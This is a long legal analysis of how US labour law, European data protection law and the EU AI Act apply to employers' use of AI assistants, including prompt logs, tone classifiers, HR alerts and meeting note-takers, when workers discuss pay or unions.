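Sometimes the score is wrong. If a classifier rates "Night shift gets a dollar less" as hostile because it sounds like an accusation, there was no misconduct to punish. In *Burnup & Sims* (1964) the Supreme Court held that when an employer fires a worker for misconduct during protected activity, its honest belief is no defence if the misconduct did not happen. That ruling binds the Board whichever test it applies to real outbursts, and an employer that relied on a classifier hardly has a better excuse than one that relied on a witness.

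The definition an employer gives a classifier may also be a problem. Merritt struck down Atlassian's later ban on attacks on a person's "character, motive, or some other attribute" because it would stop workers from saying that a manager had fired somebody for supporting a union. A classifier using this definition would flag such accusations. Under the Board's 2011 *Continental Group* decision, discipline under an unlawfully broad rule is usually also unlawful if the employee's conduct was protected.

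The assistant may have written the offending line. AI drafts can sound more extreme than users intend, and a worker who asks for a firmer message may accept a sentence about the HR director that she would not have written herself. She would have trouble disowning it because she sent it. But her employer would have to persuade the Board that it does not tolerate language that its own software had generated for her.

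## When does reading prompts and messages become unlawful surveillance in the United States?

An employer has to read a message before scoring its tone or sending HR an alert about it. American labour law limits how an employer may watch its workers organise, even if the employer never punishes anyone for what it sees.

### Watching, and seeming to watch

An employer may notice what its workers do in the open, as when a supervisor crosses the canteen and sees someone handing out union cards. The ban on spying covers only observation that is out of the ordinary. *Who's Got the Power* (Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), a white paper from two advocacy groups, cites Board cases in which managers watched workers through binoculars, posted guards where there had been none, or began sitting with workers on their breaks during a campaign.

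An employer may keep using monitoring that it adopted before workers began to organise, even if it happens to capture their organising. But the employer may not use that monitoring to watch the organisers. In 2018 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against AdvancePierre Foods, which had reviewed footage from its break-room security cameras to watch employees distributing union literature. In 2019, in National Captioning Institute, the Board held that an employer may not deliberately monitor the Facebook posts of union supporters.

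An employer can also break the law without watching anybody. The Board considers whether reasonable employees would assume from the employer's statements that their protected activities were under surveillance. In 2017 it ruled against Mek Arden, which had told staff that voice-activated security cameras were monitoring union activity. In a 1996 case, it made no difference whether the video camera pointed at workers had a tape in it, because the workers had the same reason to be afraid.

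### Logging, searching and classifying

An employer could arrive at the alert in setting C by several routes, and the law treats them differently.

An employer almost certainly acts lawfully if it has stored all chat messages and prompts for security reasons since it introduced the assistant, and nobody opens the log unless there is an incident. The *Purple Communications* majority wrote in 2014 that employers could monitor their email systems as long as they did nothing out of the ordinary, such as monitoring more during a campaign or concentrating on union activists. That rule is older than the email right that *Caesars* took away, and did not depend on it. Frerick and colleagues object that the rule rewards employers for installing intrusive tools early. They have a point, since a company that has kept every prompt for two years is in a safer position than one that starts logging the week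 after union cards appear.

If the night shift begins to talk about a union and an administrator searches the same log for "union", "raise" and the names of three likely ringleaders, the search closely resembles the one in the AdvancePierre case, where the employer could lawfully make the recording but could not go through it to look for union activity. The employer would need a reason unrelated to organising, such as a report of a threat, and a search narrow enough to fit that reason. If the product records administrators' searches, the General Counsel can obtain the search terms and the date, which are better evidence of what a manager was looking for than workers usually have.

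An AI classifier that scans every message is the hardest case, and the Board does not appear to have decided one. The employer would argue that this is ordinary observation, because the software is always on, scans messages about football as well as pay, and brings a message to human attention only when it finds a match. The worker would answer that the Board tolerates ordinary observation because a supervisor walking through the canteen sees very little, whereas the classifier misses almost nothing.

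Whether reading prompts and messages is unlawful surveillance probably depends on what the employer set the classifier to find. If it looks for harassment and flags the night-shift message by mistake, HR is in much the same position as a manager who overhears a conversation. That changes if HR then opens the rest of the worker's log to see who replied. A classifier with a category for "union interest" targets protected activity, and switching it on before any campaign should not make it lawful. Such products may exist. In Jackson Lewis' *When AI Sets the Bargaining Table* (2026), Marvin Kaplan, a former chair of the NLRB, recalls a meeting where somebody announced an AI model that could track union interest at a company from its emails, and the Democratic member beside him asked whether he had written down the company's name.

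Some tools estimate the chance of a union campaign without reading anyone's messages. Whole Foods reportedly scored its stores on more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity and distance from a union office. The surveillance cases concern employers that watch what workers do, so they don't apply well to such a score, although spending money or moving staff because of it could be unlawful for other reasons. A group score calculated from staff messages is closer to those cases because it depends on observing protected communications.

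An employer does not usually create an unlawful impression of surveillance just by announcing that it may monitor its systems. The risk grows as the wording gets more specific. Suppose a worker messages three colleagues about the night rate, and the next morning the assistant displays "I see you've been discussing pay. Shall I put you in touch with HR?" Even if the software only picked up the subject from the open thread and no manager knows about it, she would reasonably assume that one does, and the Board's test depends on that assumption.

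Prompt logs add a further difficulty because they can include drafts that a worker never sent, and those were not in the open. The Board recognises a right to keep union activity confidential from the employer, but the employer would reply that she typed the draft into company software that she knew kept records. Her position is stronger if the employer acts on what it reads. In *Parexel International* (2011), the Board found it unlawful to dismiss an employee as a "preemptive strike" before she could discuss pay with her colleagues. An employer that disciplines someone to stop an unsent draft from going out is doing nearly the same thing.

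### The 2022 proposal

General Counsel Jennifer Abruzzo tried to settle some of these questions in memorandum GC 23-02, dated 31 October 2022. Abruzzo (2022), in *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees*, argued that existing Board law already prevented employers from doing the following:

- installing new monitoring in response to protected activity, using existing tools to discover it, or giving the impression of either
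- photographing or filming workers' open protected activity without proper justification
- disciplining workers who jointly protest against surveillance or a pace of work set by software
- using personality tests to judge whether somebody is likely to seek a union
- breaking up conversations, or isolating union supporters, to prevent organising
- letting an algorithm choose applicants or impose discipline on the basis of protected activity
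- applying quotas selectively to get rid of union supporters

She added that employers must bargain over tracking technology where workers already have a union. Employers' duty to report to the Labor Department what they spend against organising can also cover surveillance technology.

Parts of this list were more settled than others. The rule on reviewing camera footage came from cases in which employers had done exactly that. The point about personality tests rested on cases in which employers had asked an applicant about union membership or made workers reveal their loyalties by a visible choice. Abruzzo based the point about the algorithm on a 1941 Supreme Court decision about refusing to hire union members and a 1992 order against a consultant who had acted as an employer's agent. She reasoned from that order that the software's supplier might be liable as well as the employer. The analogies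 are sensible, but the Board had not applied them to software.

The new part was a presumption that an employer broke the law if the General Counsel showed that its ways of watching and managing staff, "viewed as a whole", would tend to interfere with a reasonable employee's use of her Section 7 rights or stop her from using them. The employer would then have to prove that the practices were narrowly tailored to a legitimate business need that could not be met in a way less damaging to workers' rights. If it did, the Board would still weigh that need against those rights. Even if the need outweighed the rights, the employer would have to tell its staff which technologies it used to monitor and manage them, why, and what it did with the information, unless it showed that special circumstances required secrecy. Abruzzo also said she would consider further safeguards, such as limits on who could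 see the data.

In setting C, existing law lets an employer defend the log, the alert and the classifier separately, each as an ordinary practice. Abruzzo's framework covered an employer's practices "viewed as a whole," so the Board would have considered their combined effect on someone deciding whether to write to her colleagues. An employer with a genuine harassment problem could probably have kept its alert, but it would have had trouble explaining why the alert required HR to have access to every prompt from the past two years.

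The disclosure duty is in some tension with the rule against creating an impression of surveillance, since a detailed notice about scanning staff messages is likely to frighten people. Abruzzo answered that employees can protect the confidentiality of their activity only if they know what monitoring the employer is using. The night-shift worker would certainly be better off knowing about the alert, because she could then use her own phone to contact colleagues whose numbers she has.

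Employers could more fairly complain that almost any monitoring might "tend to interfere", so they would have to justify nearly all of it. The Board accepted a similar burden for written policies nine months later in *Stericycle*, but it never adopted the framework for surveillance.

### What the rescission changed

On 14 February 2025 William Cowen, the Acting General Counsel, withdrew GC 23-02 along with more than two dozen other memoranda. Cowen (2025), in *Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda*, cited the backlog of cases, writing that "if we attempt to accomplish everything, we risk accomplishing nothing." He did not say that Abruzzo had misread the law. He rescinded GC 23-02 outright but others "pending further guidance", so employers had no reason to expect a replacement.

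The rescission ended the effort to obtain the presumption and the disclosure duty, along with the instruction that regional offices send intrusive monitoring cases to the Division of Advice. The rescission matters most to workers whose employer has always scanned everything, because they needed a General Counsel willing to argue that ordinary monitoring can be unlawful.

However, the Board's decisions against AdvancePierre, Mek Arden and the others still stand. An employer that searches its prompt log for organisers breaks the same law it would have broken in 2022. Carey's later instruction on work rules doesn't obviously help the employer either, because a search is an action the employer took, not a rule.

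Proof is the larger obstacle. A dismissed worker has to prove that her employer knew about her protected activity, but federal labour law gives her no right to learn that software flagged her message. Frerick and colleagues also note that automated systems record small infractions that nearly everyone commits, which gives an employer a seemingly legitimate reason to dismiss an organiser. They cite surveys of union organisers in which the share of union elections involving electronic surveillance rose from 14% in 1999 to 32% in 2021. They want the Board to adopt a presumption much like Abruzzo's and to make disclosure a condition of lawful monitoring, but the present Board is unlikely to do so.

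### When the note-taker stays in the meeting

Many assistants also join video calls, transcribe them and send out a summary. Fortune's *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (2026) describes calls in which the note-taker keeps recording after some people hang up, captures what the others say about them, and emails the transcript to the whole team.

Suppose a night supervisor leaves a call that an AI assistant is transcribing, the workers start comparing their pay, and the supervisor receives the transcript the next morning. Nobody set out to spy, so receiving it is probably no worse than overhearing a conversation. Forwarding it to HR with the names highlighted would be more serious. A friendly reply to the team, such as "interesting chat after I left", might be too, because it shows the team that a manager has read the transcript.

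Workers who hold an organising meeting on the company's video account run the same risk if the employer has set the note-taker to join every call. The recording is routine, but a manager who opens the summary to find out who attended is doing what AdvancePierre's managers did. An employer that finds such a file is safest deleting it unread, though it would do better to let any participant switch the note-taker off in the first place.

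Cowen wanted a stricter rule for collective bargaining. In memorandum GC 25-07 of 25 June 2025, he argued that an employer or union that secretly records a bargaining session automatically violates its duty to bargain in good faith, whatever its motive. He told regional offices to issue complaints over such recordings (NLRB, 2025). He relied on *Bartlett-Collins* (1978), in which the Board held that neither side may insist on a court reporter to the point of deadlock. He reasoned that it would be odd to let a party avoid that rule by recording in secret.

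Cowen's position is not binding, and Proskauer's *NLRB Acting GC* noted that neither the Board nor a court had yet evaluated it. Ballard Spahr's *NLRB Acting General Counsel Says Secretly Recording Union Negotiations Is Unlawful* (2025) adds that it may apply even in states that require only one party's consent to record a conversation. The memorandum covers only bargaining sessions, but Burr & Forman's *NLRB GC Declares Secret Recordings in Bargaining a Per Se NLRA Violation* observes that the Board has already extended the *Bartlett-Collins* rule to grievance meetings. Cowen's reasoning could therefore apply to those too.

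An AI note-taker that runs unseen on a negotiator's laptop clearly falls under this position. One that appears in the list of participants is not secret, and the other side can object to it. A negotiator who types her own notes and has the assistant tidy them up has not recorded anything. It is unclear whether the ban covers a tool that transcribes every word but discards the audio. Cowen's reason for the ban was that secret recording destroys the openness and trust that bargaining needs, and a hidden transcript would destroy them just as thoroughly. If talks take place on the employer's account and the note-taker keeps running while the union's team confers in private, the employer may also receive a summary of the union's strategy.

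According to Reed Smith, the Division of Advice has taken the view that an employee who secretly records a co-worker may lose the Act's protection, particularly if the recording breaks state law or company policy. A worker who runs a note-taking app while sounding out colleagues about a union would therefore be safer asking their permission first.

AI note-takers that identify who is speaking may also fall under biometric privacy laws, because they may measure each person's voice. According to Littler's *AI Transcription and Note-Taking Technologies*, Colorado, Illinois and Texas require employers to get consent before collecting such data. Workers in Illinois can sue for statutory damages of up to $5,000.

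### What the wiretap act leaves open

The federal restriction on wiretapping, contained in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, forbids anyone to intentionally intercept a communication in transit. For employers, two exceptions make it closer to a notice requirement.

One exception is consent, which a single party to the communication can give. Employers commonly get it in writing when they hire someone. Courts have also inferred it, as in a 1978 case about an employee who knew of a monitoring programme and still made a personal call on a business-only phone. Merely knowing that the employer could listen does not amount to consent. The other exception covers monitoring in the ordinary course of business. An employer may listen to a call long enough to learn that it is personal, and must then stop. Courts have not settled whether talk about organising is personal or business.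 A classifier cannot follow the rule about stopping, because it has processed the whole message by the time it can tell whether the message is personal.

Both exceptions concern interception. A companion statute on stored communications generally lets an employer read what its own systems have kept, so it offers almost no protection for a prompt log. If the night-shift worker never consented, she might have an argument against an alert that copies her message on its way to her colleagues, but she would have little argument against an administrator who opens the log an hour later. Workers have a better case against a note-taker that keeps recording after the person who started it has left. Those still talking may not have consented, unless an on-screen notice told them that it was recording.

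### State laws

Most state laws on workplace monitoring allow employers to monitor workers but require them to disclose it. The table draws on Frerick and colleagues and on the final texts of two California statutes, which the bill-tracking service GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 947* (2026) and *AB 1883* (2026).

| Law | What the employer must do | Restriction or notice? |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Give notice of electronic monitoring on hiring, obtain an acknowledgement and post the notice | Notice only |
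| Connecticut, monitoring | Give prior written notice of the types of monitoring | Notice only |
| Delaware | Give prior written notice of monitoring of phone, email and internet use | Notice only |
| Maine, 2026 | Disclose surveillance before using it; avoid most audiovisual monitoring in workers' homes and cars; let workers refuse tracking apps on their own devices | Notice, with some restrictions |
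| California Consumer Privacy Act | Tell workers what it collects and why; collect only what is reasonably necessary; let them see, correct and delete data | Restricts collection |
| California AB 1883, 2026 | Not use AI surveillance tools to infer emotional states or collect neural data | Restricts two uses |
| California SB 947, from July 2027 | Not discipline or dismiss by software alone; not use automated systems to break labour law | Restricts use of results, with notice afterwards |
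| Colorado, from 2027 | Tell workers when an automated system materially influences an employment decision; offer correction and human review | Notice and review |
| Connecticut, automated decisions, 2026 | Tell workers and applicants about automated decision systems | Notice only |

The night-shift worker's employer can comply with a notice law by giving a general statement that it may monitor all electronic communications, without telling her about an alert on the word "raise". That statement also helps the employer show that she consented under the wiretap act and that its monitoring was routine under Board law.

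Under California's privacy act, a worker could ask for a copy of the data her employer holds about her, probably including her prompts, and could authorise a union to ask on her behalf. Frerick and colleagues argue that interfering with a union campaign could never be a legitimate purpose for collecting workers' data under the act. However, workers cannot sue to enforce that limit and have to rely on the state.

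Governor Gavin Newsom signed both newer California statutes on 30 September 2026. He had vetoed a predecessor of SB 947 the year before, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). The state's labour federation sponsored SB 947, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and potential penalties, as Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports.

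Legislators narrowed both bills' coverage of protected activity. In May the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) described a version of AB 1883 that would have stopped employers from using surveillance tools to infer that workers were engaging in legally protected activity. The final text does not contain that clause. AB 1883 therefore bars California employers from using AI to infer that a worker is angry, but not from using it to infer that she is about to organise. The ban on inferring emotions could still cover the kind of tone classifier discussed earlier. A score for "anger" looks like an inference about the writer's emotional state, but an employer could argue that a score for "negative" describes only the text.

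An early version of SB 947 would have barred employers from using automated systems to "identify, profile, predict, or take adverse action against" workers for exercising their legal rights, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The enacted version bars them from using such systems to "predict and take adverse action". Because of the "and", an employer that uses software to predict who will organise, and then only watches them, may not violate that clause. Another clause bans using these systems to break any federal, state or local labour law. It would seem to apply if the Board considers the monitoring unlawful, with a penalty of $500 for each violation.

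Employers are likely to challenge that use of the statute in court. Under the Supreme Court's 1959 *Garmon* decision, states generally may not regulate conduct that the National Labor Relations Act protects or forbids, and the Act forbids spying on organisers. The requirement that a human corroborate a dismissal is safer from this challenge because it applies to every worker, whether or not she has discussed her pay.

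## What may an employer in Europe read?

Under American law, the alert in setting C is safest for the employer when it is routine, because the Board treats long-standing monitoring as ordinary observation. In Europe, an employer has to justify the monitoring itself, even if it is long-standing and nobody is organising. Suppose the night-shift worker's company is in Cologne, her shift is paid a euro less, and the company's software logs her message and alerts HR.

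### Nine days of Yahoo Messenger

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer at a private company in Bucharest, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at the company's request to answer customers. He had signed rules that banned personal use of the company's computers but did not mention monitoring. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for nine days, then asked him why he used the internet more than his colleagues. He replied that he had used Messenger only for work. Within the hour the company produced 45 pages of his messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. It dismissed him, and two Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

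The European Court of Human Rights, in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), held by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect his private life and correspondence under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention binds states, so the judges reviewed how the Romanian courts had handled the dismissal. They held that even a ban on personal use cannot reduce private social life at work to zero. National courts must consider:

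- whether the employer told the worker in advance that it might monitor her messages, and what kind of monitoring it meant
- how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered the content of messages or only their flow, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results
- the employer's reasons, which must be weightier if it reads content
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
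- the consequences for the worker, and whether the employer used the results for the purpose it had declared
- safeguards, above all against reading content without prior warning

Two days before the recording began, the company had circulated a notice saying that employers had a duty to "supervise and monitor employees' work". The judges found this inadequate because it did not tell staff how the company would monitor them or that it might read their messages. A general statement that satisfies American notice laws would probably not be enough for an alert that checks every message for particular subjects.

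The judges also rejected one Romanian court's reasons for the monitoring, such as protecting trade secrets and IT systems, as theoretical. Nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu had put either at risk. An employer that says its alert is for catching harassment should therefore be able to point to a real problem and explain why the alert must also pick up talk about pay.

Ten years after Bărbulescu's dismissal, the court awarded him €1,365 for costs and nothing for lost wages. Six dissenting judges doubted that he could reasonably have expected privacy and objected that the majority had considered only what the employment courts did. The Romanian government had argued that he could have brought a separate claim under data protection law. That route matters more today, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds employers directly and allows fines of up to €20 million or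 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Finding a legal ground for the log

The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, "whether or not by automated means". Scanning the night-shift message is therefore processing, even if the software finds no match and nobody reads it, and so is storing the prompt. The employer needs a legal ground for each and must be able to show that it complies.

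European employers can seldom rely on consent the way American employers do under the wiretap act. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and the worker must be able to withdraw it at any time. Europe's data protection authorities consider that employees can rarely refuse freely, because they depend on the employer. Even if the night-shift worker agreed to the alert, the employer would still lack consent to scan replies from a colleague in the same thread who had not agreed.

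Most private employers would therefore rely on their "legitimate interests". An employer must have a lawful and genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the worker's own interests and fundamental rights must not outweigh it. (Public authorities cannot use this ground for their official tasks, so a city hospital would need a basis in law.)

A prompt log kept for a few weeks so that the security team can trace a leaked customer file could pass this test. The alert is harder to justify. If its purpose is to stop harassment, a classifier limited to threats and slurs would be enough, and a broad filter faces the same objection under *Stericycle*. An employer may fairly want to know whether the night rate is unpopular, but it could run a survey instead of reading individual messages. The worker's interests also carry more weight here than in an ordinary privacy case, because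 she is trying to act with colleagues and European law protects freedom of association as well as privacy.

### Reusing the log

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, an employer must collect data for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Suppose the Cologne company told staff that it logs prompts to investigate security incidents. Months later, HR searches the log, finds a draft in which the worker called the HR director a liar, and wants to discipline her for her tone. To decide whether this reuse is compatible, the company has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse would affect her, and what safeguards exist. Disciplining her has little to do with security, and she could lose her job.

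The company could have named discipline as a purpose from the start, but then it would have had to show that keeping everyone's prompts was necessary for discipline. That is much harder than showing it was necessary for security. The US National Labor Relations Act, by contrast, does not stop an employer from searching the log for insults.

An employer may sometimes justify a dismissal with evidence it gathered unlawfully. In 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court let an employer use footage from a visible camera to prove that a man had left the site instead of working his shift, even though the recording might have breached data protection law. The court reasoned that the law does not shield deliberate misconduct from proof, but it left room to exclude evidence obtained through a serious intrusion. A worker would have a good case that reading an unsent draft is much more intrusive than filming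 a factory gate, particularly if the draft reached nobody.

Before an employer starts processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, it must also carry out an impact assessment. In it, the employer must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to the people concerned and its measures against them. Regulators treat systematic monitoring and employees' dependence on their employer as signs of high risk, so setting C would almost certainly need an assessment. The employer should seek the views of staff or their representatives "where appropriate". If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator before going ahead.

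An assessment done honestly would reveal the night-shift problem early, because someone would have to write down what happens when a worker complains about pay. But the GDPR does not require the employer to publish the assessment, and one that a vendor filled in for all its customers may not mention collective complaints.

### When does a prompt reveal union membership?

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of data "revealing" trade union membership, along with data on health, religion, political opinions and a few other subjects, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include the worker's explicit consent, processing that employment law requires with proper safeguards, and processing needed for legal claims. Legitimate interests are not an exception. An employer may use an exception to record who belongs to a union so that it can deduct dues from their pay, but it could not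 use that exception to scan messages.

A message such as "Night shift gets a euro less. Who will raise it with HR together?" does not reveal union membership, so Article 9 does not cover it. European data law thus gives its strongest protection to union membership and only ordinary protection to workers' joint complaints, whereas Section 7 protects both.

If the worker asks the assistant to draft an email to her union representative about her membership fee, the stored prompt falls under Article 9. Her question in setting D, whether a union could help, is harder to classify because it suggests that she is not yet a member. The article protects political "opinions" and religious "beliefs", but for unions it mentions only "membership", so an employer could reasonably argue that it doesn't cover her question. The worker could answer that wanting a union is itself a political opinion. She could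 also point out that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the final authority on interpreting the GDPR, reads the article broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could indirectly reveal sexual orientation. In 2024 it treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though customers might have been buying for somebody else.

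That approach matters most for inferences. If a classifier labels the night-shift worker "probable union member", the label reveals membership in the same sense as a membership card. An error in the label should not help the employer, because the CJEU held in a 2023 case about Meta that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A label such as "interested in unions" raises the wording problem again, though an employer would struggle to explain why it wanted the label. A score for a whole store, like the ones Whole Foods reportedly used, would usually fall outside the GDPR because it does not concern an identifiable person.

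Under the Meta ruling, the prohibition also covers ordinary data that a company collects together with sensitive data and cannot separate at the time. Read literally, the ruling would make almost any prompt log or email archive unlawful as soon as one employee mentioned a union, and a court would probably try to avoid that result. An employer that stores prompts briefly for security and never analyses them by subject is in a far better position than one that sorts them by topic.

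Some national laws go further than Article 9. Since 1970 Italy has forbidden employers to investigate workers' trade union opinions. That ban covers the question in setting D, so there is no need to argue about membership.

### What a works agreement can authorise

Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt "more specific rules" for employees' data, by law or by collective agreement. In Germany, such collective agreements include works agreements between an employer and its works council, which bind the whole staff. Monitoring software often requires the works council's consent, so the agreement is a natural place to set out what the employer may log. There has been dispute over whether the agreement can also serve as the legal ground for the log.

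Two rulings have narrowed what an employer may read. One is the CJEU's *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer beim Hessischen Kultusministerium* (2023), case C-34/21, which arose from livestreamed school lessons during the pandemic. The state of Hesse had provided for pupils' consent to the video link but not for teachers', relying instead on a state law that allowed employers to process data where the employment relationship made it necessary. The court held that a rule qualifies under Article 88 of the GDPR only if it is specific to employment, differs from the GDPR's general rules, and includes suitable measures to protect workers' dignity and rights. National courts must disregard a rule that falls short and apply the GDPR directly. A clause that lets an employer process prompts "where necessary for the employment relationship" would have the same defect as the Hessian law.

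In the CJEU's *MK v K GmbH* (2024), case C-65/23, a German company had moved staff data to Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, on its American parent's server. The company and its works council had agreed on ten items it could transfer for testing, such as names, start dates and work phone numbers. The works council's chairman sued because the company had also sent his pay details, tax number, nationality and marital status. He argued that dummy data would have been enough for a test.

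In a case referred by Germany's Federal Labour Court, the CJEU held that a works agreement must comply with the GDPR's general principles, its list of legal grounds and its rules on sensitive data, as well as the conditions of Article 88. The German court had also asked whether judges should defer to the parties' view of what is necessary, since they know the company best. The CJEU accepted that the parties are usually well placed to judge this, but held that national courts must be able to review the agreement's compliance in full. The parties may not make compromises for economic or practical reasons that weaken the GDPR's protection.

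For setting C, this means that the Cologne works council could not trade access to the staff's prompts for a higher night premium. If an agreement allowed HR to read everything, a single worker could still challenge it, and a court would ask whether the reading was necessary. An agreement can add protection, however. It might limit access to two named people, delete prompts after 30 days, require a works council member to be present when somebody opens the log, and ban searches for union terms.

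The Workday case ended on 8 May 2025. According to a CJEU digest of national rulings, the Federal Labour Court found that transferring data beyond the agreed items was not necessary, and that the chairman's loss of control over his data was damage in itself. It awarded him €200. A worker is unlikely to sue for that sum alone, but an employer that had logged thousands of people in the same way could owe much more.

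### Guidance and fines

The EU's data protection authorities gave their fullest joint advice on monitoring at work in 2017, before language-model assistants existed. One of their examples, software that scans outgoing email for leaks of company data, still fits these assistants closely. The authorities wrote that the employer should make the rules for flagging a message fully transparent, and that the software should warn the sender before the message goes out so that she can cancel it. Under that advice, the Cologne worker would see a notice that her message was about to trigger an alert to HR. Like the disclosure duty Abruzzo proposed, the warning would protect her privacy but might also frighten her into silence.

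Fines over employers' records of their staff vary widely. In 2020 Hamburg's regulator fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million after managers at a service centre in Nuremberg kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, partly to judge their performance. In April 2025 Italy's regulator fined the Lombardy regional government €50,000 over its records of staff email traffic, kept for 90 days, and web browsing, kept for a year. Among other things, Lombardy had not first reached the agreement with staff representatives that Italian law requires. The email records showed who wrote to whom and when but not the text, whereas a prompt log holds the text, including drafts, so the Italian decision should worry an employer that keeps prompts for a year by default.

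Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and is still bound by the Convention, so *Bărbulescu* applies there too. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. The regulator expects employers to tell workers what they monitor and why, and to choose the least intrusive means. It considers consent usually unsuitable and warns that monitoring messages can pick up sensitive data by accident. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since removed the balancing step for a short list of purposes, including preventing crime. An employer might be able to rely on that change for alerts about fraud, but not for alerts about pay.

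Formal protection is stronger in Europe than in the United States, but enforcement is often weak. The Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which has ties to Germany's Social Democrats, drew on experts in ten EU countries for *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond* and concluded that workplace data rights are "widely underenforced".

### Asking to see the log, and the proposed changes

FES considers the right of access an exception to that pattern. A worker in Cologne can ask her employer for a copy of her personal data, which should include her prompts and any alert that named her. The CJEU held in 2023 that a patient could demand his dental records without giving a reason, even if he wanted them for a malpractice claim.

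In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing this right as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. An employer could refuse a request, or charge for it, if the worker was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data. The BDA, the German employers' confederation, supports a limit. Its *Making GDPR access rights workable in practice, reducing the burden on undertakings* (2026) argues that employees make strategic requests that cover years of data and overwhelm small companies. FES replies that requests with another purpose can be legitimate, for instance when an employee needs working-time records to prove unpaid hours. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* warns that employers could more easily refuse requests that unions support. A European Trade Union Institute study, described in Turki's *Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken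 sein* (2026), likewise concludes that the package would weaken employees' data rights.

Both sides have a point about burden and purpose, but the Commission's wording would directly hurt the night-shift worker. If HR called her in after the alert, she would want the log to defend her job, and her employer could say that her purpose has nothing to do with data protection. The EU's data protection authorities proposed a better test. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they welcomed a clearer definition of abuse but wanted it to depend on abusive intention.

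The Commission also proposed new exceptions to Article 9 for developing and operating AI systems. These could matter a great deal for prompts about unions, since an assistant that stores such prompts is an AI system in operation. The authorities asked for a clearer scope. Another proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data, which might have taken some logs outside the GDPR once the vendor replaced names with codes. The member states rejected that change, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. But they would let companies train AI on personal data on the ground of legitimate interests, subject to a right to object, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). That would help vendors that want to learn from staff prompts.

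None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. They can negotiate a final text with the European Parliament only after it settles its own position, which it was due to do in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful. The Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reports in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's talks have paused because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party.

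## How does the EU AI Act treat these assistants?

The proposed changes to data protection law have stalled, but a companion proposal amending the EU's AI Act became law in July 2026. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and regulates AI systems mainly by how people use them. It bans a few practices outright and permits a longer list of "high-risk" uses, several of them in employment, subject to detailed duties. Other systems face a few transparency rules or none.

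Most of the duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, the party that uses the system at work, has fewer. When the company in Cologne buys an assistant, the vendor is normally the provider and the company is the deployer.

The EU AI Act classifies workplace tools largely by whether they monitor or evaluate people. The alert in setting C is therefore subject to heavy duties and the rewrite in setting B to almost none, although the rewrite may do more to stop the night shift from acting together.

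### Emotions in a voice and emotions in a text

Article 5(1)(f) forbids the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists this as one of nine bans. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission does not think the ban covers a tool that labels the night-shift message "angry", though it may seem to.

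Article 3(39) of the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or physical behaviour. In its February 2025 guidelines on the banned practices, the Commission applied the same limit to the ban in Article 5(1)(f). The law firm Freshfields includes facial expressions, posture and keystroke patterns in biometric data. Written words do not count. Lewis Silkin (2025), another law firm, cites the Commission's example of a system outside the ban, which is software that analyses the sentiment of a text to define its style or tone. CMS notes that the ban does cover a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger.

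An assistant breaks the law if it guesses that a worker is irritated from the rhythm of her typing, but not if it guesses this from a message such as "Night shift gets a euro less". Similarly, a meeting note-taker may not mark a speaker as frustrated because of her voice, but it may score the transcript for frustration. This distinction fits the concern that software reads faces and voices unreliably. It does not fit the other justification in the Act's preamble, the imbalance of power at work, which is the same whichever data the employer uses.

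A worker's lawyer could argue that the ban in Article 5(1)(f) is not limited to biometric data, because the article never mentions it. The CJEU could accept this argument, since the Commission's guidelines do not bind it, but the Act's definition of emotion recognition and its preamble both support the Commission's narrower reading. California's new ban on inferring workers' emotional states may reach further than the European one.

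### Monitoring and evaluating workers

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 4(b) covers AI systems intended for decisions about terms of work, promotion or dismissal, or for allocating tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits. It also covers systems intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers, which matters most for assistants.

The fullest interpretation of this entry is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The public consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission intended to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines will not be binding, but the national authorities that enforce the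 Act will probably use them as a starting point.

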